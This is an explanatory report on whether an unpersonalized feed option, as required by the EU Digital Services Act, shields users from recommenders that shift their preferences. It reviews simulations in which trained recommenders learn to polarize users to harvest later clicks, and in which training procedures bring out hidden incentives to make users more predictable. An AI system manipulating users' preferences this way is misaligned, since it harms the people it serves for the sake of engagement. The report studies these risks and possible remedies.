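# Does an unpersonalized option protect people from systems that shape their preferences?

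## What is an unpersonalized option, and what is it meant to prevent?

An unpersonalized option is a version of an online service that decides what a user sees without predicting what that particular user will like. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one (Pershan and McCrosky, *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act*, 2023). Privacy and user control were among the reasons for the rule. This report examines a further hope, that the option will protect users from influence. Feeds and AI assistants that learn about their users may change what those users believe and want, and users might avoid this by turning the learning off.

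Take a woman who uses X, the social network that was once Twitter. Her app has two tabs. Under "For you", X gathers recent posts from accounts she follows and from accounts she has never heard of, then ranks them with a neural network that it trains continuously on likes, reposts and replies, according to X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*, a help page. X (2026) has also published code for this tab, with notes that give the arithmetic. A model reads the history of what she liked, answered and shared. For each candidate post it estimates the probability that she will like it, reply, repost it, pause on it, follow its author, mute the author, report the post, and so on. The score of the post is then

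$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \cdot P(\text{action}_i)$$

where the weights $w_i$ are positive for actions such as liking and negative for blocking, muting and reporting. Posts with high scores go to the top.

The "Following" tab needs far less information about her. The same help page calls it "not personalized" because it shows only posts from accounts she follows, newest first, so it uses only her follow list. But X has since started using Grok, its AI model, to order the tab, leaving newest-first order as a menu option, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X*. Social Media Today reported that Grok's ranking draws on her past interactions and the topics she has engaged with. The tab can therefore be personalized or not, depending on a setting inside it, and she can't tell which from its name.

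A "For you" feed is an optimizer, meaning a system that selects its outputs to raise a measured score, such as time spent or approval. It also relies on profiling, which in EU data protection law means the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour. A personalized feed is a stream of posts that such predictions select or order, so a feed can be personalized even if it contains no posts from strangers. For example, Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes a ranking system that handles only posts from friends, pages and groups the user has already chosen. The system narrows these to about 500 and scores each one, using signals such as how often the user has scrolled quickly past the same friend in the last seven days.

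A platform can optimize its recommendations without profiling anyone. For example, it could show everyone in Portugal the videos most likely to keep the average Portuguese viewer watching. The EU duty concerns profiling, so a platform can meet it and still optimize what it shows.

### What can change in a user

Preference shaping happens when a system changes what its user wants or values, whether or not anyone intended it to. Other changes are easy to mistake for it. For example, if a user's feed goes from one political quarrel in ten posts to five in ten, she will probably click on more quarrels. Her click log will then look as if her taste has changed, even though only what she sees has changed so far.

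Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, formally separate a user's preferences from her clicks. They write her preferences at time $t$ as a list of weights $u_t$ and a post as a list of features $x$. The post's value to her is $u_t^T x$, the sum of each feature times her weight for it. Her clicks depend on $u_t$ and on which posts she is offered. A preference shift is a change in $u_t$. Nobody observes $u_t$ directly, so a researcher has to infer it from her choices, ideally by offering her the same ten posts before and after the suspected shift. If she used to pick the gardening video and now picks the video of a quarrel, and also looks for quarrels on other apps, her preferences have probably changed.

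Beliefs and attitudes differ from preferences and from each other. A belief is something a person takes to be true. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites the finding that people rate a fake news story as more accurate once they have seen it before. An attitude is how favourably a person regards someone, a group or a policy. She might grow colder towards people who vote for the other party without changing what she believes about them or what she likes to read. An experiment that finds a shift in one of these does not establish a shift in the others.

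The average can also change without any individual changing. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and put off moderates. Its readership becomes more extreme even if no reader changes their mind.

Some preference shaping is welcome. If a feed introduces someone to birdwatching and he is glad of it, the feed has still shaped his preferences in the sense defined above. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that only a user's preferences about her own preferences can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. An unpersonalized option doesn't distinguish between them, so it removes the welcome shifts along with the unwelcome ones.

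### Four kinds of unpersonalized option

Companies and researchers have used the idea of a feed without personalization for some quite different products.

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. It involves no prediction, but it still relies on a follow list that earlier recommendations may have shaped. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who had used X's algorithmic feed began to follow the political activists it promoted, and kept following them after it was turned off. Pershan and McCrosky raise a separate concern that a follow list can reveal personal traits, such as ethnicity if people tend to follow others of their own. Of the four kinds of unpersonalized option, this one probably reflects the most of a user's past behavior.

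A popularity feed shows widely viewed posts to everyone in a region. TikTok's *An update on fulfilling our commitments under the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes one for European users who turn personalization off. Their main and live feeds show popular videos from where they live and from around the world, and search returns popular results from their region in their preferred language. Pershan and McCrosky judged that coarse location and language are too little data to infer much about a person. But as long as most people stay on the personalized feed, what it shows them helps decide which videos count as popular, and therefore what users who have opted out see. TikTok also keeps its separate feed of followed accounts, which is in chronological order, and leaves the follow list unchanged.

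Researchers test randomly drawn posts more often than companies offer them. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an Indian video and image app that resembles TikTok and replaced the personalized feed of about two million users from February to December 2023. The app's algorithm stores a list of preference weights for each user, much like $u_t$ above. For the treated users, the experiment replaced this list with random numbers from a region centred on the average user's weights, and kept the user's chosen language. The result was roughly the feed of somebody with average tastes, where the average came from people on the personalized app, so posts did not all have the same chance of appearing.

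Removing personalization affected users differently. Kalra looked at "toxic" posts, mostly abusive political posts aimed at India's Muslim minority. Users who had seen the most of these before the experiment saw 49% fewer without the algorithm than comparable users who kept it, while those who had seen the fewest saw about three more a month than the ten they would otherwise have seen.

Carroll and colleagues use a random recommender in their simulations to approximate having no recommender, and call the resulting changes in taste "natural". They treat random posts as the neutral baseline for measuring influence. This seems to me a questionable description of life without a feed, because people would instead ask friends, search, or read a newspaper, and none of these resembles seeing random posts.

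YouTube's version is the emptiest. If a user turns her watch history off and has no significant earlier history, her home page shrinks to a search bar and a side menu, according to YouTube. Turning the history off only stops new videos from being added. She also has to delete the old ones to stop the company from basing recommendations on them, according to YouTube's *View, delete or turn watch history on or off*. Her channel subscriptions and "Up next" remain. "Up next" suggests further videos based mainly on the one she is watching, so a single search can lead her back into a chain of recommendations.

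With any of these options, the company may keep collecting data. Sitra (2024), a Finnish public innovation fund, warned users that turning recommendations off does not stop platforms from recording their behaviour or profiling them. So a user who switches back to the personalized feed after a month may well find that it fits her better than before.

### What has to be true for the option to protect anyone

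The option protects people only if they switch to it, switching changes what they see, and that change prevents or undoes the influence. The share of people who switch is called uptake.

An unpersonalized option does little overall if few people switch to it or if switching barely reduces the system's influence on them. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 users in 100 switch and that switching halves the influence on each of them. If they are typical users, the option removes 2.5% of the total influence on the population. It removes less if the people a feed influences most are also the least inclined to leave it.

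The second condition can fail unnoticed. A user who mostly follows accounts that the algorithm recommended may find her chronological feed rather familiar. Someone with average tastes would also notice little difference on Kalra's random feed, because her personalized feed was already close to the average.

Preventing personalization from shaping preferences is enough for a new user who never turns it on, but someone who has used a personalized feed for five years needs its effects undone. Turning personalization off doesn't always reverse them. If she has come to believe a false story, for example, removing that story from her feed doesn't correct the belief.

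The option might also protect people who never use it. A company that earns money from attention loses some when a user leaves the personalized feed and spends less time on the platform as a result. If heavy-handed influence drives people out, an optimizer that accounts for departures would be pushed toward milder influence, which would benefit everyone who stays. Low uptake would not refute this, because the threat of departure can work even if nobody leaves. But the argument requires people to leave *because of* the influence. If they leave only when they are bored, the threat rewards a more absorbing feed, which may also be more influential.

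### How to read an experimental effect

People who choose a chronological feed probably already differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups would tell us little about the feed's effects. Experimenters therefore assign feeds at random, which makes the groups alike on average in everything else. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the feed caused the difference.

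Suppose experimenters randomly select 500 of 1,000 users of a personalized feed and tell them to switch to a chronological feed. The other 500 stay where they are. After seven weeks, all of them rate a politician from 0 to 100. The average rating is 58 in the group told to switch and 60 in the other group. This difference of −2 points is the intention-to-treat effect, the average difference between the groups as they were assigned, whether or not everyone complied. If only 400 of the 500 actually switched, the −2 still counts all 500, because dropping the 100 who ignored the instruction would let people choose their own group. If the instruction affected only those who followed it, and nobody in the other group switched, the average effect on the 400 is −2 / 0.8 = −2.5 points.

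Whether 2 points is a lot depends on how much people's ratings differ to begin with, which the standard deviation (s.d.) measures. If ratings have an s.d. of 20 points, the effect is −2 / 20 = −0.1 s.d. On a bell-shaped distribution, that would move a person from the middle to about the 46th percentile. Dividing by the s.d. also allows rough comparison between experiments that used different scales.

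Chance alone produces some difference between any two groups. With 500 people in each, the 95% confidence interval here runs from about −4.5 to +0.5 points, so the experimenters could not rule out that the feed had no effect. With 10,000 in each, it would run from about −2.6 to −1.4, which would rule that out. An experiment that finds no effect may have missed a small one, so it matters how large an effect it can exclude. Kalra found no difference in political attitudes between users with random feeds and users with personalized ones, and reports that the survey could rule out changes of 5 percentage points or more, but not smaller ones.

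We also can't infer from an effect on individuals what would happen if everybody switched. Kalra changed the feeds of 1% of the app's users, so the people who write the posts had no reason to change what they posted. Some effects may not show up in individuals at all. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that a chronological feed consistently reduced the division of the debate into separate camps, an effect visible only in the network as a whole.

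## How can a recommender change what its users want?

A recommender learns from behaviour that its own recommendations have influenced. Krauth, Wang and Jordan, in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, describe a cycle in which the system makes recommendations, collects users' responses and retrains on them. If last month's recommendations changed what users want, this month's retraining fits the system to their changed preferences, and it bases its next recommendations on those.

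Krueger and colleagues named this auto-induced distributional shift, a change in the data a system receives that its own earlier outputs caused. A crash-prediction system trained on summer traffic will also receive unfamiliar data in January, but that shift isn't auto-induced because the weather caused it. Sometimes designers intend the system to cause a shift. For example, a collision alarm that works makes drivers brake, which prevents the crashes it predicted.

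The shift becomes a problem when a company scores a recommender on how well it predicts or satisfies its users. The score can rise because the predictions have improved or because the users have become easier to predict. Suppose an app has 100 equally active users, and its recommender guesses whether each will click on a quarrel or a recipe. Fifty users click on the quarrel 90% of the time, and the other fifty click on each equally often. A recommender that always guesses "quarrel" is right 70% of the time.

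Now suppose 25 of the undecided users get tired of quarrels and leave. The same guess is right 77% of the time for the 75 who remain, although nobody's taste has changed. Or suppose everyone stays, but the undecided users start to click on the quarrel 70% of the time. The guess is then right 80% of the time. In both cases the score rises even though the recommender gets no better at guessing.

Statisticians distinguish covariate shift, a change in who uses the service, from concept shift, a change in what a given user clicks on. Only concept shift can involve preference shaping, and a log of clicks isn't always enough to tell the two apart.

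An optimizer behind a popularity feed could also gain from changing its audience's tastes, because the same videos will satisfy more people if those tastes converge, although it couldn't aim different videos at different people.

### When training reveals an incentive

A system has an incentive to change its users whenever changing them would raise its score, but it may never learn to act on that incentive. For example, a recommender that gets credit only for the current click gets none for making tomorrow's user more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. In 2020 they built two very small tests of whether a seemingly harmless change in the training procedure could reveal it.

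In the first test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each in any single round. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other varies less in the next round and becomes easier to guess. A learner fails if it sacrifices accuracy in the current round to make the next one easier.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current round, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it is acting on an incentive that was supposed to stay hidden.

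Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as learning speed. The scoring rule stayed the same, but a learner that happened to cooperate in earlier rounds now scored better than its rivals, so the procedure copied it. With large populations, learners often failed both tests.

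A longer view of the future can't fully explain the failures, because they also occurred when the procedure selected learners after every round. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, failed the second test even without a population, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. This is apparently because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round and is receiving the reward for that, which makes cooperating look more rewarding than it is.

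The third experiment simulated a simple news site. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. The user's interest in the top article's topic always goes up, and her loyalty to the site rises or falls depending on how much that topic interests her. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and typically collapsed to a single type after a few hundred steps.

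The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than about 60% of the time. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. This suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can benefit from changing people, which is a concern if recommenders keep improving.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping. It rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that if one learner makes the next round easier, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. In the two small tests, this reduced failures to nearly the ordinary level, although cooperation still reached 20% in one configuration with ten learners. Context swapping didn't work on the toy news site.

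The users on that site would have changed under any recommender, because the researchers wrote the change into the rules, so the experiment measures only what the training procedure added. It also required users to come and go faster than their tastes changed. For real companies, it supports a fairly narrow warning that engineers can alter how a system treats its users by tuning it differently, without changing the goal they gave it. Krueger and colleagues add that the problem can arise wherever human feedback is part of training, which would include language models that learn from users' ratings.

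### Recommenders that plan ahead

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that bring the most total reward over a whole sequence. A recommender trained this way is rewarded for clicks that come long after a recommendation, so it has a direct incentive to change users in ways that make them click more later. Facebook and other platforms had begun to adopt the method when Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, asked what such a recommender might learn to do.

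In a hypothetical example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photos. The recommender's records for them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Her clicks depend on opinions that the recommender doesn't observe, and what she reads may change those opinions. So a recommendation can affect her later clicks, and the recommender's reward for them, by changing her opinions.

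Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when a recommender exploits its influence on users' preferences. Their test compares the strategy the system learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two ever recommend different things, the system is exploiting its influence, whether or not it has any intention to do so. The test would be hard to run on a real platform because nobody can observe what would happen without that influence.

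In one simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation has five users, ranging from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Whenever a left-leaning or right-leaning user gets an article from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

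Manipulating the strong-left user might bring more clicks than showing her only left-wing articles. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks from her on average. Suppose, for illustration, that eight right-wing articles were enough to push her to the ceiling. Those eight would bring about 0.8 clicks, and the 22 left-wing articles after them would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The trained recommender learned a strategy of this sort. For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it showed left-leaning users left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. After that, it showed them left-wing articles until the end. It did the reverse with right-leaning users. The centrist, whom the simulation's rule couldn't polarize, got what she already liked. The pattern also appeared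 with users who weren't part of the training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a crude strategy that picks sources at random for the first ten articles and then sticks with whichever has done best. It earned a similar reward, and they find it alarming that training kept arriving at the more manipulative strategy anyway. The comparison is imperfect, however, because about three of the ten random articles come from the opposing side, so the crude strategy also polarizes people a little by accident.

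The simulation's results also depend on the rule that opposing articles make people more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this rule from research on social media users and describe their version as greatly simplified. They use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, but the only thing that changes in their simulated users is the probability of clicking. The simulation shows that a recommender trained this way can learn to change users when its recommendations can influence them, but not how many real people can be influenced this way or how strongly.

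One possible fix is to model a user's preferences at the start and reward the recommender only for content she would have liked then. Changing her preferences would then not increase the recommender's reward. But a user who became interested in politics on her own would keep getting a feed without it. To avoid this, a designer needs to estimate how her preferences would have changed without the recommender's influence.

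### Comparing users with who they would have been

Carroll and colleagues tried to supply that account in 2022. Their simulated users choose from a list of items according to

$$P(\text{choose } x) \propto P(x \text{ in the list}) \cdot e^{\beta\, u_t^T x}$$

where $u_t^T x$ is the item's value to the user, as before, and $\beta$ measures how consistently she picks what she values. With a low $\beta$ her choices are close to random. Her preferences also move. At each step she drifts towards preferences that she expects the feed to satisfy, while giving some weight to the ones she has now. If a feed is full of quarrels, life on it is more pleasant for somebody who likes quarrels.

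Carroll and colleagues made $\beta$ higher in certain regions of the space of possible preferences. Users whose preferences fall in those regions choose more consistently and engage more, so a recommender can increase engagement by moving people into them. The researchers then trained a short-horizon recommender, which maximizes engagement at the current step, and a long-horizon one, which uses reinforcement learning to maximize total engagement.

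To judge the results, the researchers needed preference changes they were willing to trust, which they call "safe shifts". The simplest is no change at all, which makes the user's initial preferences $u_0$ the standard. The other is the "natural" change under random recommendations, their stand-in for a user who could see and weigh all available content herself. They then asked how much a user with each of these sets of preferences would have valued the items that the actual user chose.

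The penalty builds those judgments into training. With equal weights, the penalized recommender maximizes

$$\sum_t \left( u_t^T x_t + u_0^T x_t + (u_t^{\text{random}})^T x_t \right)$$

so it loses reward if it moves someone towards content that her other selves would have disliked. Carroll and colleagues report the following totals, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | Value to the current self | Value to the initial self | Value to the self with a random feed | Sum |
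|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, planning ahead raised engagement by about 31%, and users ended up with items that had no value under their initial preferences. The short-horizon recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but by less. So a platform can't rule out preference shaping just by avoiding long-horizon training.

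The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, since the penalized system was trained to maximize that sum. The drop in engagement is perhaps more informative. Carroll and colleagues call it slight, but a company that depends on engagement would notice it, because the penalized long-horizon recommender produced 30% less engagement than the unpenalized one, and less than the plain short-horizon one.

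A real platform can't look up its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from records of what users saw and chose. A recommender trained using this model and the penalty still scored well on users' true preferences. But the model overestimated the unpenalized long-horizon recommender's sum, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly, though a company relying on it would have underestimated the damage done by the worse one.

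### What later work has added

These three studies, from 2020 to 2022, are all simulations. The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, and no real person's preferences changed. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which manipulation would benefit the recommender, and that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences happens in practice.

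Direct measurements are still scarce. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) gives some of the reasons. Studies of real users face restrictive platform policies, short observation periods and limited scale, while simulations depend on their assumptions. Cheng (2024) calls a platform's power to influence its users "performativity" and describes estimating it from ordinary usage records as challenging. One obvious difficulty is that a recommender shows gardening videos to people who already like gardening, so a correlation between what people see and what they like is little evidence of which came first.

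Much of the newer work is therefore still simulation, but with more complex users. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who notice that recommendations influence them and sometimes deliberately ignore them. Its companion, *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), models a user whose opinion starts at −1 while the system keeps recommending content at +1. If she consumes it passively, her opinion moves as far as the model allows. If she steadily cuts back, her opinion returns to −1. If she cuts back only when her opinion has drifted too far, it is within 0.1 of −1 at the end of each period, and she gets the best result of the three strategies.

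The model assumes that people return to their original opinions, so this result is not evidence that the effects of personalization would wear off for someone who switched it off after years of use. The assumption comes from a psychological theory called hedonic adaptation, which holds that people drift back to a baseline after temporary changes. If the model had instead assumed that opinions stay where a feed leaves them, cutting back would have stopped further drift but reversed nothing.

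*SimUSER* (2025) uses language models to simulate users instead of hand-written rules. Fifty of these simulated users scrolled through a film service that recommended only action and horror. They came to rate films in those genres more highly, particularly after more than 20 pages, and tended to give lower ratings to very different genres. This matches the established psychological finding that repeated exposure can increase liking in people, but it isn't independent evidence because a language model may have learned this pattern from text about people.

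### A campaign that retrained an algorithm

The best recent evidence of the loop on a live platform comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026). The study covers one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should sleep. For about a week, the platform added a bonus to these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The bonus stopped for each user once they had received one of the videos.

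Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treated group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the comparison group. During the campaign, the treated group spent 14.75% *more* time on the app in the small hours, and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks after the bonus ended, use in those hours was still 3.6% higher. The increase in total use lasted about six weeks.

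The treated users' feeds also changed. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up a 3.9% larger share of their recommendations than of the comparison group's, and anime a 2.5% larger share. The share for books was 2.4% smaller, and the share for cars was 1.8% smaller. Categories generally gained more if, before the experiment, they had tended to appear in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos.

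Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had detected tastes that users already had. In their account, it had underestimated some people's interest in celebrity entertainment and so rarely showed them any, which gave it little chance to correct the error. The campaign forced it to show them this content, they responded, and it updated its estimates of their interests. If Luo and colleagues are right, the users' preferences may not have changed at all.

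To test the idea, the researchers split the number of videos watched in each category into the number recommended and the fraction of those that people watched. Recommendations rose most for categories with links to celebrity content. The fraction watched rose in almost every category, but not more in those with links to celebrity content. If the celebrities had advertised their own kind of entertainment, that fraction should have risen most for related videos. Live streams, which a separate system recommends, gained no viewers, which is evidence against the explanation that people came to like the app more in general.

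The discovery account fits the Indian experiment's evidence that tastes are fairly stable, but some details fit it less well. Celebrity entertainment, the category whose appeal the recommender had supposedly just discovered, gained only 0.58% in share after the campaign, far less than games. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates lean that way, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

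The response is also puzzlingly large. Among people who got a reminder only because of the bonus, late-night use rose by an estimated 93% during the campaign week, apparently because of one clip that generally lasted under 30 seconds. The researchers also treat each day of a user's activity as a separate observation, which makes the results for that week look more precise than they are. The increases in overall and late-night use are large enough to hold up after correcting for this, but some of the smaller shifts between categories might not.

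Habit could have contributed too. A person who stays up until three for a week may keep doing so, whatever the recommender has learned about her. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns, and wouldn't rearrange their feeds across 38 categories. That is a good reason to think the recommender changed, but the users may have changed too.

If the campaign's effect is stored in the app's profile of a user, she can escape it immediately by switching to an unpersonalized feed, which doesn't use the profile. If the campaign has changed her own habits or tastes, she will bring that change to the new feed.

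### Freezing the profile

An experiment can separate a change in users from the recommender's learning about them by stopping the profile from learning. Suppose a company wants to know how eight weeks of a new, more quarrelsome feed affects people. One group gets the new feed for all eight weeks, and a second group keeps the old feed until the last day, then gets the new one. Suppose that on that day the first group clicks on 12% of posts and the second on 8%. The eight weeks of experience made a difference of 4 percentage points, but the recommender was also learning about the first group during that time, so its members may click more only because their posts suit them better.

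The company therefore needs a third group that also gets the new feed for eight weeks, but with recommendations based on its members' profiles from before the experiment. If this group clicks on 9% of posts on the last day, then 1 of the 4 points comes from changes in the people and the other 3 from changes in their profiles. If the Chinese experiment had included such a group and its late-night use had stayed high, better targeting couldn't have been the reason.

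A company can vary the design by giving a long-exposed user the profile of a similar person who hasn't had the new feed, or by personalizing for a group of similar users together, so that each user's own history has little effect on her recommendations. The correction mattered on an advertising system at Google, where estimates of how much users had changed depended on whether personalization was on during the measurement. The gap between the estimates grew with the difference between the two groups' profiles.

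The arithmetic assumes that the two effects add up, which may be false. Someone who has acquired a taste for quarrels may respond more strongly to recommendations based on a profile that reflects it. Freezing a profile also makes recommendations worse as the profile goes out of date, and worse recommendations may themselves change how people behave. Users' responses to advertising have taken many months to settle, and few experiments last that long. Even without these problems, the third group would show only a change in clicking, which could be a change in habits or expectations rather than in what people want.

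Moving someone from a personalized feed to a chronological one is a rougher way to do the same thing. Her profile no longer affects which posts are selected, so any influence that persists must lie in her, in her follow list, or in what other people post. The switch also changes which posts she sees, which a freeze tries to avoid. With either method, a user who has spent five years on a personalized feed enters the experiment already influenced by it, as does everyone in the comparison group.

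## Can the chance to leave restrain a system that changes preferences?

The argument that an unpersonalized option restrains a company even if few people use it assumes that users compare the two versions of the service and leave if the personalized one serves them worse. If they do both, an optimizer can't shift users' preferences far without losing users.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proved a version of this. They define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it can cause in people by changing its algorithm. Take a woman who makes videos for a platform. Suppose a recommendation is worth 10 to her, and her best option elsewhere is worth 7. She will then spend at most 3 on altering her videos to suit the algorithm. In general,

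$$P \le 2L\,\Delta\gamma$$

where $P$ is the firm's power, $\Delta\gamma$ is the surplus its service offers over the alternative (3 in this case), and $L$ converts costs into amounts of change. The 2 is there because her current videos and her future ones could each lie up to $\Delta\gamma$ from her original style, in opposite directions. A better alternative shrinks the surplus and lowers the limit. In a simple model with two competing firms, the power of each falls to zero. Personalization helps the firm, because it can then push every person to her own limit at once.

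The proof measures each person's costs from her original position, so the surplus limits the total change however many steps it takes. If the video maker got used to her new style and began to measure from there, the firm could get another 3 out of her the next month. She also knows that she is adapting and dislikes having to, whereas someone whose tastes drift as she scrolls may not notice or mind.

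The chance to leave can restrain a system that changes preferences only if users notice the influence, judge it by preferences it hasn't altered, and have an alternative that the company running the system hasn't made worse.

### Noticing the influence

A user who finds a feed worse than the alternative can leave it without knowing that it influences her. But her ability to leave gives the company no reason to avoid influence that feels fine to her and that she would object to only if she knew about it.

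People often misjudge what has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants had both AI summaries and user reviews. They generally ranked the reviews as more helpful, but the summaries were more influential about twice as often as participants ranked them higher. These participants were already sceptical of AI, so telling them to be sceptical would probably have achieved little.

Warnings have had mixed results. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment with 669 writers. Some had to acknowledge pop-up warnings, such as one that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. Without a warning, 57.8% strictly preferred the AI's version of their paragraph to their own. The warnings didn't reliably change that figure or how often people edited the AI's text. *Warning labels shift perceptions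 of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbots that take the user's side in a personal matter.

However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warnings reduced persuasion. The effect was clear in a study of 1,992 people, but in a second study of 1,216, it was barely statistically significant for one kind of warning and just short of significance for another.

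All four experiments tested AI tools rather than feeds. They suggest that people can sometimes resist an influence if someone warns them about it, but a feed works over months and normally comes with no warning. The writers' behaviour also suggests that some people will knowingly accept an influence to get something else they like, such as clearer prose.

To compare the two versions fairly, people also need to have tried both. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who discover their tastes by consuming things. They learn little if they always consume the same things together. For example, someone whose feed always mixes gardening with quarrels can't easily tell which keeps her reading.

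### A user who never leaves

Suppose, though, that a user compares the two feeds every week, accurately and at no cost. She would ideally like a share $p = 0.2$ of her posts to be outrage. Her satisfaction with a feed that shows a share $s$ is

$$1 - |s - p|$$

so she loses 0.1 for every ten percentage points by which the feed misses her ideal. The unpersonalized feed always shows 0.05. The company earns more from outrage, so the personalized feed shows $p + 0.1$, slightly more than she wants. Each week, $p$ moves halfway to what the feed showed her. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) uses the same kind of rule, in which a person's new opinion is a weighted average of her old opinion and the recommended content.

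| Weeks elapsed | Her ideal share | Share shown | Satisfaction with personalized feed | Satisfaction with unpersonalized feed | Personalized feed by her original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

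She never leaves the personalized feed. At the start she prefers it to the alternative by 0.90 to 0.85, and after ten weeks by 0.90 to 0.35. By her original preferences, she should have left after the second week, and by week ten the personalized feed is worth only 0.40 while the alternative is still worth 0.85. She gets no warning, because her satisfaction with the personalized feed stays at 0.90 every week and only the alternative seems to her to get worse.

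The option to leave does limit how far the company can overshoot her ideal in the first week. Her ideal starts 0.15 above what the unpersonalized feed shows, so she will prefer to leave if the personalized feed overshoots it by more than 0.15. But suppose the company overshoots by exactly 0.15, and she stays when she likes the two feeds equally. Her ideal moves to 0.275, which is 0.225 above the unpersonalized feed, so the company can overshoot by 0.225 in the second week and by about 0.34 in the third. The limit grows by half each week. By the fourth week, she would stay even if the company showed her nothing but outrage.

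If tastes are fixed, the chance to leave does restrain the system. A user whose ideal share of outrage stays at 0.2 leaves as soon as the actual share passes 0.35, whether that happens in the first week or the hundredth. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (2024) analyses a market in which users leave for good once their recommendations fall below a fixed standard. A company that knows this standard has reason to take it into account when choosing what to recommend.

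Real people may be somewhere in between. Suppose the user's ideal moves as before but also slips a quarter of the way back towards 0.2 each week. With the same overshoot of 0.1, her ideal settles at 0.4 and the feed settles at half outrage. By her original preferences, this feed is worth 0.70 and the alternative 0.85, but by her new preferences she favors the feed by 0.90 to 0.65. The damage is smaller because her ideal keeps slipping back. The option to leave doesn't reduce it, since she always prefers the feed to the alternative.

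Some people may also resist deliberately, like the simulated users in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, but they would have to notice the influence first.

The comparison can also mislead her if the unpersonalized feed, like the personalized one, changes her tastes. Suppose she switches after ten weeks, and her ideal then moves half the remaining distance to 0.05 each week. On the first day she rates the new feed at 0.35. After three weeks she rates it at 0.92, slightly higher than she ever rated the old one. If she had tried it for only a day or two, she would have gone back. The example assumes that tastes recover this easily, which would need to be tested with real people.

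### An alternative the company controls

The unpersonalized feed in the example stays the same throughout, but the company that runs the personalized feed usually runs this one too. Anything that makes the unpersonalized feed less pleasant lets the company push her preferences further without losing her. If clumsy design lowers her initial rating of it by 0.10, to 0.75, the permitted first push rises from 0.15 to 0.25. Making the option harder to use has the same effect. The gap can also widen without any sabotage if the company's engineers work only on the personalized feed.

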